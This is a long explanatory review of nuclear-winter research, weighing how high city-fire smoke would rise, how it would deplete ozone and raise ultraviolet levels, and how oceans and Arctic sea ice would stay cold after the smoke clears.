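In Cheung and colleagues' 12 Tg simulation, the world's surface warmed before it cooled. In the first northern summer, the ground received 13 watts per square metre less sunlight, yet the world's surface was about 0.36°C warmer than normal because the hot smoke layer sent extra infrared radiation down and the ground lost less heat to the air above. Nobody had described such a warming before. The result comes from a single model with a coarsely divided stratosphere, so it needs to be repeated in other models, though many earlier results also rest on only a few models.

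The models diverge again when they include the other carbon compounds in smoke. Pausata and colleagues found in 2016 that adding 15 Tg of these compounds to 5 Tg of black carbon increased the first-year loss of sunlight by about 20%. Wagman and colleagues found an increase of about 75% for the same mixture. These compounds could therefore deepen the dimming early on, but also shorten it if they keep the smoke from rising as high.

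### Would five million tons get that high?

Every soot lifetime in the table comes from a simulation that starts with the soot already close to the stratosphere. Researchers assumed this starting position based on separate estimates of how cities would burn. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues published a Los Alamos simulation of a burning American suburb that also covered the earlier stage, modeling how the fire spreads and the smoke rises.

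Reisner and colleagues' result differs from the standard scenario more in the height of the smoke than in its amount. Without rubble to smother the flames, one simulated explosion produced about 0.037 Tg of black carbon, or 3.7 Tg for a hundred explosions. Robock, Mills and others assume 5 Tg. But less than 7% of the black carbon rose above 12 km, and most of the rest stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Reisner and colleagues concluded that a war of this kind would be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter.

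Robock and his colleagues at Rutgers and the University of Colorado replied in 2019 that the simulation had not produced a firestorm. In a firestorm, separate fires merge under a single column of rising air, which draws in wind from every side, and nearly everything in the area burns. In a conflagration, the other main kind of fire, the wind can drive a moving front from street to street. The simulated suburb had too little fuel per square metre for a firestorm, whereas the scenario assumes dense cities in India and Pakistan. The Los Alamos simulation also covered only 40 minutes, while the firestorm at Hiroshima lasted two to three hours.

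The critics also objected that the simulated air was dry. Real air contains water vapour, which condenses as a plume rises and cools, releasing heat that pushes the plume higher. The critics pointed to pyrocumulonimbus, the moist thunderclouds that form over large wildfires and can carry smoke into the stratosphere.

Reisner and colleagues answered that such wildfire clouds are exceptional and that nobody had shown that city fires would behave like them. They also ran their model with a much heavier fuel load, about 73 grams per square centimetre, which produced a firestorm. They estimated the load in Hiroshima, a city of closely packed wooden houses, at about 10 grams per square centimetre. They also estimated that the whole Hiroshima fire made about 0.02 Tg of black carbon, a little over half of what one explosion produced in their suburban simulation. They took this as evidence that they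 had not underestimated the soot.

That comparison is a fair point about the amount of soot. A hundred Hiroshimas would produce 2 Tg, so the standard scenario requires each modern city to produce two and a half times as much soot as Hiroshima did. A crowded megacity full of fuel, plastics and asphalt could produce that much, but this is an assumption. The comparison also doesn't show whether the smoke would rise as high as the Rutgers and Colorado group expects.

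Later work supports the critics on moisture. *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022), by Tarshish and Romps, calculates that a dry plume can rise to the bottom of the stratosphere only if it is still at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air when it leaves the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In their simulations, dry firestorm plumes were no more than 30°C warmer, while plumes in moist air reached the stratosphere. A dry simulation will therefore tend to keep smoke too low, even when it represents the fire correctly.

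Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2021) got similar results in *Upper troposphere smoke injection from large areal fires*. They found that moisture affected the amount of smoke reaching the upper air more than any other local condition, and that faster wind kept the smoke lower. Two of the co-authors, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, are on the Colorado side of the dispute, so the study is not independent. But Wagman's simulations also produced much lower plumes when the air held half the normal moisture.

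This means the season of the war could matter more than the climate simulations suggest. Mills and colleagues simulated a war starting in May instead of January and found no significant difference. But they had placed the soot high up in both cases, so the comparison couldn't show whether dry winter air would have kept it lower. The clouds that form in moist air lift smoke, but they can also rain some of it out.

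The dispute about fuel remains even when moisture is taken into account. Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, found that weak fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 km up and hardly affected the climate. More intense fires sent more smoke into the upper air and caused more cooling. The Los Alamos result may therefore be about right for suburbs, while the Rutgers and Colorado result may be more accurate for the most flammable city centres. The effect of a real war would depend on which places the weapons hit and how much there is to burn, and researchers have poor data on the amount of fuel in most of the world's cities.

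### The cloud over Hiroshima

Of the two cities attacked with nuclear weapons, only Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima. Explanations include a shortage of fuel, gaps that stopped the flames, and hills that shielded buildings from the heat of the explosion. The 5 Tg war scenario assumes that all hundred explosions start large fires, which seems pessimistic given these two cases.

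Hiroshima does offer evidence about how high smoke rises. In 2026, David Romps, the co-author of the 2022 work on moisture, led a study that estimated the height of the smoke from the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes the method. The navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 7.4 km up and 750 to 764 km away. According to a military memorandum, the crew lost sight of the cloud because of haze rather than the curve of the Earth, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon.

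Simple geometry gives a first estimate. If light travelled in straight lines, an aircraft at height a above an Earth of radius R would see the horizon at a distance of √(2Ra), or about 308 km. The crew could see something beyond the horizon, at a total distance D, only if its height was at least

h = (D − √(2Ra))² / 2R

With D at 750 km, this comes to about 15 km. But air bends light slightly towards the ground, which lets people see farther round the curve of the Earth, so they could have seen a lower cloud too. Romps and colleagues reconstructed that day's weather to calculate the bending and ran 100,000 simulations, varying the aircraft's position and height and the state of the atmosphere. They concluded with 95% confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 km.

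The estimate would still hold if the memorandum contained an error. If the cloud did sink below the horizon at that moment, its top was at roughly the calculated height instead of above it. The two words in the log are not enough to establish whether the crew really had the cloud in sight until the navigator made the entry, or whether they were looking at smoke from the fires rather than the remains of the bomb's own cloud. Those uncertainties matter more than a possible error in the memorandum.

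Taken at face value, the result suggests that smoke from a burning city does not always stay low. It also fits an older estimate of 9 to 12 km for the firestorm that conventional bombing caused in Hamburg in 1943. But Romps and colleagues place the Hiroshima smoke in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, so it would still have needed self-lofting to reach the stratosphere. The height of the smoke's top also does not show how much soot was up there, which is what Los Alamos and its critics disagree about most.

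### What wildfires have tested

Since 2017, some very large wildfires have put enough smoke into the stratosphere to test the models against satellite measurements. Smoke from fires in western Canada in August 2017 rose from 12 to 23 km within two months, Yu and colleagues reported in 2019. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, quoted Robock as saying that the match between the model and the plume "validates our calculations that we've done before".

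The match adds observational evidence to the theory of self-lofting, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the nuclear calculation. The researchers chose the share of black carbon that made the model fit the observed rise, a share of only about 2% of the smoke. They also found that ozone breaks smoke down. The smoke's actual lifetime in the stratosphere was 40% shorter than in a standard model without this reaction. The reaction attacks the other carbon compounds in smoke, so it might shorten the lifetime of nearly pure soot by less.

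The Australian fires of 2019–20 were larger. Some of their smoke rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, and isolated bubbles reached 35 km, but most of it stayed below about 22 km. The smoke warmed the surrounding air by less than 4°C, whereas the soot in simulations of the 5 Tg war heats parts of the stratosphere by 80°C or more. The best estimate is that about 1 Tg of smoke reached the stratosphere, of which only about 2.5% was black carbon. That is roughly 0.02 Tg, less than a two-hundredth of the soot in the 5 Tg war.

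City smoke probably contains a larger share of soot than wildfire smoke. Cheung and colleagues point out that large urban fires run short of oxygen, which leaves more of the carbon only partly burned. Nobody knows how much larger that share is. If city smoke resembled wildfire smoke, it would behave like the Australian plume, and the estimates of long smoke lifetimes would be wrong. If it were mostly black carbon, we could learn little from the Australian fires about how high it would rise.

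The National Academies committee also used the Australian fires to estimate what share of a fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere. It estimated that the fires produced 7.5 ± 5 Tg of smoke, of which 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg reached the stratosphere. Dividing the central estimates gives 15%, but after allowing for the uncertainties, the committee arrived at an average share of 28%, with an error almost as large. Both percentages are above the share that got past 12 km in the Los Alamos simulation and far below the near-total lofting in Robock's, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out either result. The average also includes many fires that never formed a thundercloud, and the most intense fires probably sent a larger share of their smoke into the stratosphere.

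INSPYRE, a NASA project, is collecting more measurements to learn which fires form smoke-carrying thunderclouds and why. In August 2026 one of its research aircraft sampled smoke from a fire called Widemouth 2 at about 12 km, a height that forecast models do not usually include, NASA reported. Another carried a new heat-sensing camera at 65,000 feet (20 km), according to CIRES (2026), an environmental research institute in Colorado. Such flights can show how much heat a fire needs to send smoke high, but they cannot measure the soot from a burning city.

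### The National Academies' verdict and the UN panel

The National Academies committee did not take a side in its 2025 review. It judged that scientists understand the climate system fairly well but know much less about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. It found that different reasonable assumptions about smoke could lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario". Its main finding was that researchers had done too little modelling, had organised it poorly and had not tested the models thoroughly enough.

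The committee recommends a series of model intercomparisons, in which several groups run the same scenario to see how their models differ, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. It also wants researchers to map the fuel in cities, test their plume models against wildfires, and run each climate model with many assumptions about smoke instead of a single standard one.

The committee's military assumptions imply less smoke than those of many earlier studies. It thinks that a country would probably fire about half of its weapons and keep the rest in reserve, and that planners would aim mostly at targets outside cities. In the 5 Tg war, by contrast, all hundred weapons explode over cities, though that scenario was never meant as a forecast. A leader who wanted revenge, or whose military targets happened to be in towns, could burn many more buildings than a planner would advise.

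The review is more useful as a list of research to do than as an answer to the question Congress asked. The committee called the length of its list of recommendations "daunting" but declined to rank them. It reported lifetimes from two to eight years without judging which were more likely, though it had much of the evidence to do so, including the tests of stratospheric circulation and the composition of wildfire smoke. It also put its faith in model intercomparisons, despite remarking that models of sulphate, a much simpler kind of particle than smoke, remain quite uncertain after three decades of research. If every group starts with the same 5 Tg at the same height, a comparison could show why the lifetimes differ but not whether the 5 Tg would reach that height.

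In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel to conduct a broader assessment of the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since the late 1980s. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The panel's mandate covers physical and social effects, from local to global and from the first days to decades later, including climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. That leaves little time for anyone to build the fire models that the National Academies committee called for, so the panel will probably have to work with much the same range of estimates of how much smoke a war would produce and how long it would last.

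## The ozone layer when smoke is included

The 1985 National Academies committee calculated how much ozone a nuclear war would destroy, but left out the heat that smoke would absorb. Kao and colleagues included it five years later. According to the 2025 National Academies review, the smoke in their three-dimensional model warmed large parts of the stratosphere by more than 50°C, and the amount of ozone overhead fell by as much as 15% in 20 days. The simulation gave no recovery time because computers then could not run it much longer.

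Mills, Toon and colleagues (2008), in *Massive global ozone loss predicted following regional nuclear conflict*, simulated the ozone layer for ten years after a much smaller war. In their simulation with 5 Tg of soot, 4 Tg reached the stratosphere. The weapons had a total explosive yield of only 1.5 Mt, and the calculation left out nitric oxide from their fireballs. Global ozone still fell by 20% to 25% and stayed that low for five years. The 1985 committee had expected a 17% loss over the northern hemisphere from a war with more than 4,000 times the explosive yield.

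### How hot smoke removes ozone

Ozone breaks down faster in warm air. When an oxygen atom meets an ozone molecule, the two can turn into ordinary oxygen:

O + O₃ → 2O₂

An oxygen atom and an ozone molecule react only if they collide hard enough, which happens more often in warm air. In the 2008 simulation, the stratosphere stayed 30°C to 60°C warmer than normal throughout the first year. Between 20 and 30 km up, where ozone is most plentiful, the extra heat made this reaction three to six times as fast for the same amounts of gas. It also made the reaction in which nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone two to four times as fast. That reaction is the first step of the cycle that worried the Academy in 1975.

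The smoke also strengthens the nitrogen cycle that destroys ozone. As the plume rises, it carries up nitrous oxide, which reactions in the stratosphere turn into nitrogen oxides. The circulation that brings stratospheric air back down also slows to less than half its normal speed for several years, so the nitrogen oxides stay longer. In the simulation, the cycle at first destroyed ozone at more than twice its normal rate and took about eight years to settle down.

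A feedback limits the damage because where ozone thins, ultraviolet light reaches deeper into the stratosphere and splits more ordinary oxygen, whose atoms then form new ozone. This held the loss to about 10% in the tropics for the first three or four years. The feedback was weaker elsewhere, and Mills and colleagues found losses of 25% to 45% at middle latitudes and 50% to 70% in the far north. Over Antarctica, the usual spring ozone hole did not form for two years, because the air was too warm for the icy clouds on which chlorine becomes active. From the third year, ozone-poor air arrived from lower latitudes and left Antarctica with less ozone than there is in today's hole.

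Substantial losses continued for another five years. In a second simulation with only 1 Tg of soot, the global loss peaked at 8%, and ozone was within a few per cent of normal by the sixth year.

Damage to living things grows faster than ozone loss. According to figures that Mills and colleagues cite, a 10% loss at middle latitudes raises DNA damage by about 28%, and a 40% loss raises it by 213%.

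### Darkness first, ultraviolet light later

Soot absorbs ultraviolet as well as visible light, so it partly offsets the loss of the ozone it destroys. After a war that produces 5 Tg of soot, this effect is small because the soot blocks only about 10% of the ultraviolet light. For several years after a 150 Tg war, the soot blocks more ultraviolet light than the ozone loss lets through.

In 2021 Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated both wars with a model in which smoke also blocked the sunlight that drives ozone chemistry. Rutgers University's *Climate change from a nuclear war's smoke could threaten global food supplies* (2021) reports that global ozone fell by 25% after the 5 Tg war and took 12 years to recover. The recovery was faster than in the 2014 simulation by Mills and colleagues because Bardeen's team let the soot clump into particles more than half a micrometre across, which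 fell out sooner.

The 12-year recovery time is probably the time until most of the ozone is back. The National Academies committee gives the same loss a half-life of about five years. If the loss peaks at 25% between the second and third years and then halves every five years, about 7% of the ozone is still missing in year 12, unless recovery speeds up towards the end.

After the 150 Tg war, ozone fell by up to 75% worldwide and 65% in the tropics, and it stayed low for about 15 years. The simulation ended then, so it could not have shown a longer recovery. The smoke made the stratosphere so dark that the reactions that make and destroy ozone ran at less than a quarter of their normal rates, and heat was no longer the main cause of the loss. Little new ozone formed. The heated air had let water vapour rise from below, and hydrogen compounds made from that vapour kept destroying the remaining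 ozone.

At first, the smoke blocked more ultraviolet light than the ozone loss let in. UV-B, the part of ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn, fell by about 90% at the ground within six months. For the first four years, people would have been at risk of rickets because their skin could not make enough vitamin D. But the smoke cleared before the ozone recovered, so UV-B rose above its normal level after about seven years and peaked in the eighth or ninth.

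The height of that peak is less clear. The National Academies committee puts it at 10% to 20% above normal, while *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40% from the same simulation. In the tropics, the simulated UV index rose above 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme, but the model's normal values in much of the tropics were already 20 or more, so the increase was smaller than a comparison with 11 suggests.

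The two wars therefore have different sequences of hazards. After the 5 Tg war, the cold, the dim light and the strong ultraviolet light arrive and fade together. After the 150 Tg war, the ultraviolet light becomes dangerous as the darkness lifts. Daylight would be a poor measure of recovery in that case, because the light that plants use is back to normal after about ten years, when outdoor work is close to its most dangerous. UV-B stays high until about year 15.

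Survivors might also have to adapt twice, because crops chosen to tolerate cold may not tolerate ultraviolet light. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which extra UV-B cut wheat yields by 12% to 20%. Simulations of harvests after a nuclear war have generally not included UV damage to crops.

### What the Australian fires revealed

Bardeen and Mills both treated smoke as pure soot and ignored chemical reactions on its surface. The Australian fires of 2019–20, which Susan Solomon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described to MIT News in 2023 as "really a wake-up call", showed that those reactions matter for ozone.

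Solomon's group estimated that about 1 Tg of smoke from the fires destroyed 3% to 5% of the ozone over southern middle latitudes, and attributed the loss to chlorine. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydrogen chloride dissolves more readily in organic smoke particles than in the sulphate droplets usually found there, and reactions on the particles then convert it into ozone-destroying forms. Heating is an unlikely explanation for the loss because this mostly organic smoke warmed the air only slightly.

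The National Academies committee scaled this result up and found that 5 Tg of Australian smoke could plausibly destroy 10% to 25% of the ozone at middle latitudes. That much smoke would contain only about 0.1 Tg of black carbon, so the estimate doesn't apply to the standard 5 Tg war, in which the black carbon alone weighs 5 Tg. But it means that smoke could seriously harm ozone without heating the stratosphere much.

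The missing chemistry would probably make the ozone loss larger, but the organic material could also make it smaller if it replaced some of the soot and so kept the smoke from rising as high. The committee did not say which effect would be stronger. The loss could plausibly be deep but end earlier than the soot-only models suggest.

In *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, Yook and Solomon (2025) added the new chemistry to a simulation of the 5 Tg war, along with the chlorine and bromine that a burning city would release from plastic pipes, cables, window frames and flame retardants. In the simulation, global ozone fell by about 40% within the first year, and the loss over the Arctic exceeded 80%. In *Transient Responses of Northern Hemisphere Wintertime Circulation to Stratospheric Soot Injection*, Yook, Solomon and Stone (2026) call this Arctic loss an ozone hole.

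That result depends heavily on the 3 Tg of chlorine they put into the upper air. They relied largely on measurements of burning buildings and vehicles to estimate that the fires would release about 3.25 Tg, so they assumed nearly all of it would get that high. But hydrogen chloride dissolves easily in water, so rain in the plumes would probably wash some of it out on the way up. The 40% estimate therefore looks high for this amount of soot.

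### A smaller war nearer the equator

A newer version of the model that Mills and Bardeen used gives a much smaller loss. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that 5 Tg of black carbon from a war between India and Pakistan would destroy about 12% of the world's ozone. Adding organic material increased the loss. The 12% figure is only about half of what Bardeen found, and the abstract doesn't explain the difference.

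Their main result is that soot from a tropical war did about three times as much damage to the ozone layer per ton as soot from a US-Russian war. In their simulations, an Indian-Pakistani war with 5 Tg of black carbon did about as much harm as a US-Russian war with 16 Tg. Zhuo explains in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) that air rises more strongly in the tropics, so smoke released there climbs higher, stays longer and spreads more widely. In the model, ultraviolet levels rose by up to 30% even in tropical areas.

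The explanation fits what scientists know about the stratosphere's circulation, but the headlines overstate the result. A 12% loss would be serious, but it would not come close to destroying the ozone layer. The 16 Tg of soot is about a tenth of the amount in the standard scenario for a US-Russian war. Cheung and colleagues, who include Zhuo and Pausata, consider 10 to 25 Tg plausible if the two countries use only part of their arsenals, but an all-out war could do far more damage.

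Three simulations of the same 5 Tg of black carbon produced global ozone losses of 12%, 25% and 40%. All three used versions of one American climate model. Stenke and colleagues used a different model in 2013, and the ozone losses they found were broadly similar to those in the 2008 study after the National Academies committee adjusted for how much smoke reached the stratosphere. This similarity supports the basic mechanism but doesn't help to choose between the chlorine assumptions.

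### Counting skin cancer deaths

Xu and colleagues turned the ultraviolet levels from Bardeen's and Yook's simulations into deaths from skin cancer. For each type of cancer, they used the relation

ΔI / I = C × ΔUV / UV₀

Here I is the normal death rate, UV₀ is the normal yearly dose of ultraviolet light, and C is the percentage by which deaths rise when the dose rises by 1%. They applied this to each age group, using the extra dose built up over a lifetime, and reduced it for people with darker skin. They assumed that ultraviolet light returned to normal when each simulation ended, after 10 or 15 years.

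| Simulation | Change in deaths by the end of the simulation | Change in deaths over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg war, Bardeen | 5,300 more | 21,200 more |
| 5 Tg war, Yook | 9,800 more | about 75,000 more |
| 150 Tg war, Bardeen | 8,500 fewer | 15,800 fewer |

The harm outlasts the ozone loss, as in the Academy's 1975 estimate. But by the same data, skin cancer kills about 72,000 people in a normal year, or 7.2 million in a century, and the largest figure in the table would raise the century's total by about 1%.

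These numbers assume that the world keeps its population of the year 2000, with no deaths from the war or from famine, and that people spend as much time in the sun as before. The population assumption makes little difference after the 5 Tg war but a large one after the 150 Tg war, because most of the people whom the darkness protects from skin cancer would already have starved. When Xu and colleagues allowed for famine, the largest reduction in skin cancer deaths shrank from about 17,000 to 1,100.

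The two 5 Tg estimates also differ partly because the models have different baseline levels of UV-B. UV-B peaks at about 0.68 watts per square metre in both simulations, but Yook's model has less UV-B in normal times, so the same peak is a rise of up to 55% there and only about 20% in Bardeen's. Some of the extra deaths in the second row of the table may therefore come from the lower baseline rather than the chlorine.

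### Three to ten years, by another route

The recovery times have changed less since 1975 than the explanation for them:

| War | Main cause of the ozone loss | Peak loss | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Mt (1975 estimate) | Nitric oxide from fireballs | 30–70%, northern hemisphere | 3–10 years |
| 1 Tg of soot (2008) | Heat from smoke | 8%, global | About 6 years |
| 5 Tg of soot (2021) | Heat from smoke | 25%, global | 12 years |
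| 150 Tg of soot (2021) | Darkness and extra water vapour | 75%, global | About 15 years |

The results are similar partly because the same slow circulation removes both nitrogen oxides and soot from the stratosphere. But the 1975 method would have predicted almost no ozone loss from a 1.5 Mt war fought with small weapons. Nitric oxide from fireballs now appears to be a minor factor even in a large war. When Bardeen and colleagues included the nitric oxide from a 5,000 Mt Cold War arsenal in their simulation of a 150 Tg war, the global ozone loss changed by no more than about 10%.

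The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pamphlet also treated the loss of ozone and the rise in ultraviolet light as simultaneous. With 150 Tg of smoke in the air, ultraviolet light at the ground would peak in about the eighth or ninth year, when, by the 1975 estimate, the ozone layer would have almost fully recovered.

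## Oceans and sea ice after a US-Russian war

About ten years after a war that produces 150 Tg of smoke, nearly all the smoke is gone and sunlight at the ground has returned to normal. But the sea is still cold, and the extra Arctic sea ice lasts to the end of even the longest simulations. This is the best-developed physical argument that a nuclear war could cause changes that outlast its smoke.

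### A cooling of nine degrees

Alan Robock and colleagues first simulated a war that produces 150 Tg of soot with a modern climate model in 2007. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and compared the results. Both teams spread the soot evenly over the United States and Russia during one week in May. The newer model had a finer grid and simulated soot particles clumping together and growing, while the older one kept them at a fixed size.

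In both models, the ground received only 30% to 40% of its normal sunlight for the first six months. The world's average temperature fell by more than 7°C within a year and was about 9°C below normal at its lowest. The interiors of North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than usual for up to three summers. In the newer model, the nightly low in Iowa rose above freezing only once in two years. At its lowest, global rainfall was about half of normal.

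This cooling is about seven times what the National Academies committee gives for the 5 Tg war, but it comes from thirty times as much soot. Once the smoke layer is thick enough to absorb most of the sunlight, adding more has less and less effect on temperature.

In the newer model, sunlight stayed below 40% of normal for three years and returned to normal after about ten. Temperature recovered only partly. Fifteen years after the war, the world was still 0.5°C to 1°C colder than normal, and Coupe and colleagues described a colder climate "with no sign of further warming". Recovery was slower in the older model because its small particles stayed in the atmosphere longer, and that simulation ended after ten years.

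The two models agree well on how deep the cooling would be, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both simulations start with 150 Tg of soot already high in the air, which is the most disputed assumption. Coupe and colleagues also point out that a shock this large tends to outweigh the differences between models. The rest of the argument about the ocean depends on this assumption about soot.

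### Why the sea lags behind the sun

A cold surface loses less heat than a warm one. Once normal sunlight returns, a chilled surface therefore takes in more heat than it loses, and it warms up. How fast depends on how much material has to warm. Let T be the number of degrees below normal, C the heat needed to warm one square metre of the surface layer by 1°C, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) the reduction in heat loss for each degree of cooling. Then

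C · dT/dt = −λT

The solution is the same exponential decay that describes the smoke, with an e-folding time of

τ = C/λ

The National Academies committee treats the well-mixed top layer of the ocean as nearly 70 m deep. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 million joules, so C is about 290 million joules per square metre per degree. If λ is 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, a plausible value chosen for illustration, dividing C by λ gives about 240 million seconds, or 8 years. A λ of 0.8 would give nearly 12 years, and a λ of 1.8 about 5.

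On land, only the top couple of metres of soil change temperature, and they hold about as much heat as 1 m of water, so the same division gives about six weeks. Land temperatures therefore follow changes in sunlight closely, while the sea takes about a decade to catch up. But land cannot fully recover while the ocean is still cold, because the wind brings ocean air over it.

The calculation assumes a constant layer depth, but cooling deepens the layer. Surface water becomes denser as it cools, so it sinks and mixes with the water beneath. In the 150 Tg simulation, the mixed layer deepened from about 75 m to more than 200 m. The formula gives a response time of 22 years for 200 m of water. When sunlight returns, the surface water warms and becomes lighter, so it stays on top and partly seals off the cold water below. The ocean therefore cools faster than it warms, and the surface can be close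 to its normal temperature while a lot of cold water remains underneath.

### Deep water after a 5 Tg war

Even the 5 Tg war chilled the deep ocean in the 2014 simulation by Mills and colleagues, the first of that war to combine a full-depth ocean with sea ice, land and atmospheric chemistry. They ran it for 26 years instead of the usual ten because the cooling lasted so long. The top 100 m of the ocean stayed more than 0.5°C colder than normal through year 12. Sunlight took 20 years to return to normal, a late recovery that reflects their high estimate of how long soot lasts. The world's surface was still 0.25°C to 0.5°C colder than normal in years 20 to 23, and the water at a depth of 1,000 m was still cooling when the simulation ended.

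An earlier simulation of the same war, by Stenke and colleagues, included only the top 50 m of the ocean. Mills and colleagues argue that this made the simulation recover too quickly. Fifty meters of water has a response time of only five and a half years by the formula above, and the model had no deeper water to continue cooling. A model with a shallow ocean can simulate the first few years fairly well but will underestimate the recovery time.

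The extra sea ice also outlasted the smoke. In the Arctic, sea ice covered 10% to 25% more area than normal in years 4 to 7. Around Antarctica, the increase peaked at 20% to 75% between years 7 and 15, and ice cover was still 5% to 10% above normal in the last years of the simulation.

### Thirty years of a simulated ocean

Harrison and colleagues extended the Coupe team's simulation of a war producing 150 Tg of soot to 30 years and studied the effects on the ocean. They also examined 15-year simulations of five wars between India and Pakistan, with 5 to 47 Tg of soot. Their model, the Community Earth System Model, divides the ocean into 60 layers and tracks nutrients and three groups of phytoplankton, the drifting algae that feed most marine life.

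After the 150 Tg war, the average sea surface was about 6°C colder than normal in year 4. The cold took longer to reach deeper water, so cooling at 100 m peaked in year 6, at 4°C below normal. By year 15, the largest remaining difference was at a depth of about 200 m. After 30 years, the upper ocean was still about 1°C colder than normal.

The cooling briefly strengthened the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which warm water flows north near the surface, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The surface water became so cold and dense that much more of it sank. *A new ocean state after nuclear winter*, a conference abstract about the same work, reports that the flow peaked seven years after the war at more than 60 million cubic metres a second, over five times its normal strength. It then returned to its pre-war strength.

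Arctic sea ice spread by up to 10 million square kilometres, an increase of more than half, and reached the Baltic and the Sea of Japan. When the cooling eased, the ice settled at a larger size than normal, and thirty years after the war its volume was still more than double.

Phytoplankton growth fell by nearly half within months. In the far north of the Atlantic, it stopped for about a year, because there was hardly any light and deep mixing carried algae below it. The mixing also brought up nitrate, a nutrient that later helped growth rise above its pre-war level. By year 20, growth was about 6% higher than before the war worldwide, and 20% to 30% higher across the tropics and subtropics.

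This gain did not occur in northern waters, where cold, nutrient-rich conditions favoured diatoms, a group of algae with glassy shells. Their sinking remains carried iron down, and the resulting shortage limited growth despite the extra nitrate.

| Quantity in the 150 Tg simulation | Furthest from normal | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the ground | 30–40% of normal, first six months | Normal after about 10 years |
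| Global surface temperature | About 9°C colder, years 1–3 | 0.5–1°C colder at year 15 |
| Temperature of the upper ocean | 6°C colder at the surface, year 4 | About 1°C colder at year 30 |
| Atlantic overturning | Five times normal, year 7 | Back to normal |
| Arctic sea ice | Over 50% more area | More than double the volume at year 30 |
| Phytoplankton growth | Nearly 50% lower, first months | About 6% higher at year 20 |

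Marine life may not have recovered even when growth is back above its old level. Harrison and colleagues thought that food chains might collapse and that some species found only in one area might die out, particularly in coastal waters, where the cooling is severe and many animals cannot move away. They based this on general biology and not on the simulation, which contains nothing larger than plankton. Snider (2022), announcing the results for the National Center for Atmospheric Research, wrote that a war would collapse the marine food web, which is a stronger claim than the simulation supports.

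### Simulated decades, extrapolated centuries

The simulation covers only the first 30 years, so Harrison and colleagues are extrapolating when they say they expect the ocean to take hundreds of years to recover at depth and the changes to Arctic sea ice to last thousands of years.

The researchers estimated how much longer the water at each depth would take to recover by dividing the remaining temperature gap by the speed at which it was closing in the last ten years of the run. For example, a gap of 1°C that shrinks by 0.05°C a year would close in 20 years. The estimates were 15 to 20 years for the top 100 m and about 80 years for water between 200 and 400 m down. The method gave no estimate at about 600 m, because the water there was still cooling.

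These figures are times to full recovery only if the temperature gap closes at a constant rate. If it closes exponentially, as the formula for τ implies, they are e-folding times. Water at 200 to 400 m would then keep 37% of its remaining cooling after 80 years and 10% after about 184 years. In the top 100 m, the remaining cooling would fall to 10% after another 35 to 46 years. So the published figures are probably too short if "recovery" means that nearly all of the cooling has gone.

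The rates are uncertain. The comparison simulation without a war stopped about 20 years after the date of the war, so it did not cover the last decade of the war simulation. For that decade, the researchers used the comparison run's final years and corrected for drift, the slow change in a model ocean that has not fully settled. This matters a lot at 600 m, where the result is a small difference between two slow trends. They also ran the 150 Tg war only once. One run is enough to establish a cooling of several degrees, which is far larger than any natural fluctuation, but it is weaker evidence for how fast the last degree of cooling disappears.

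The estimate of "hundreds of years" at depth therefore depends mostly on other research about how slowly the ocean adjusts. Estimates for the response to added carbon dioxide range from about 200 years for the upper ocean to thousands for the overturning circulation. There is a sound physical reason for this slowness. One of the researchers told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that water that sinks in the North Atlantic may not come back up for hundreds or even thousands of years. The researcher also called it "scary" that the ocean never recovered in some simulations, but those simulations stopped because the team ran out of computing time.

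### A new state or a slow return

Harrison and colleagues claim hysteresis in temperature and nutrients only in the loose sense of a slow recovery. They expect the "new ocean state" to be an extremely long transition, not a permanent condition, so the National Academies committee overstates the finding when it describes the ocean as moving towards a new equilibrium. The overturning circulation doesn't show hysteresis in the strict sense either, since it regained its old strength within the 30 years.

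The claim about Arctic ice is stronger. It is that the ice has probably reached a new stable state, because it reflects enough sunlight to keep the region cold. Ice in such a state would stop shrinking while still well outside its normal range. But the ocean beneath the ice was also still too cold. If the ocean takes many decades to warm, the ice could look stable for 15 or 20 years and then slowly melt back.

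Researchers could find out by putting the expanded ice on an ocean of normal temperature and seeing whether it survives, or by running the simulation for several centuries. Climate scientists already run models that long for other purposes. *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (2026) includes simulations of 1,000 to 3,000 years with the sun 4% to 9% dimmer than today. A nuclear winter would be far darker but would last only about a decade, so ice would have much less time to build up.

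The National Academies committee found no evidence that wars producing up to 150 Tg of soot would cause a runaway ice feedback that keeps the Earth cold for decades or centuries. The simulations support this finding, because the ice stops spreading and most of the cooling disappears. But ice can delay a recovery without growing out of control, and the committee did not explain why the Arctic ice in Harrison's simulation was still there after 30 years.

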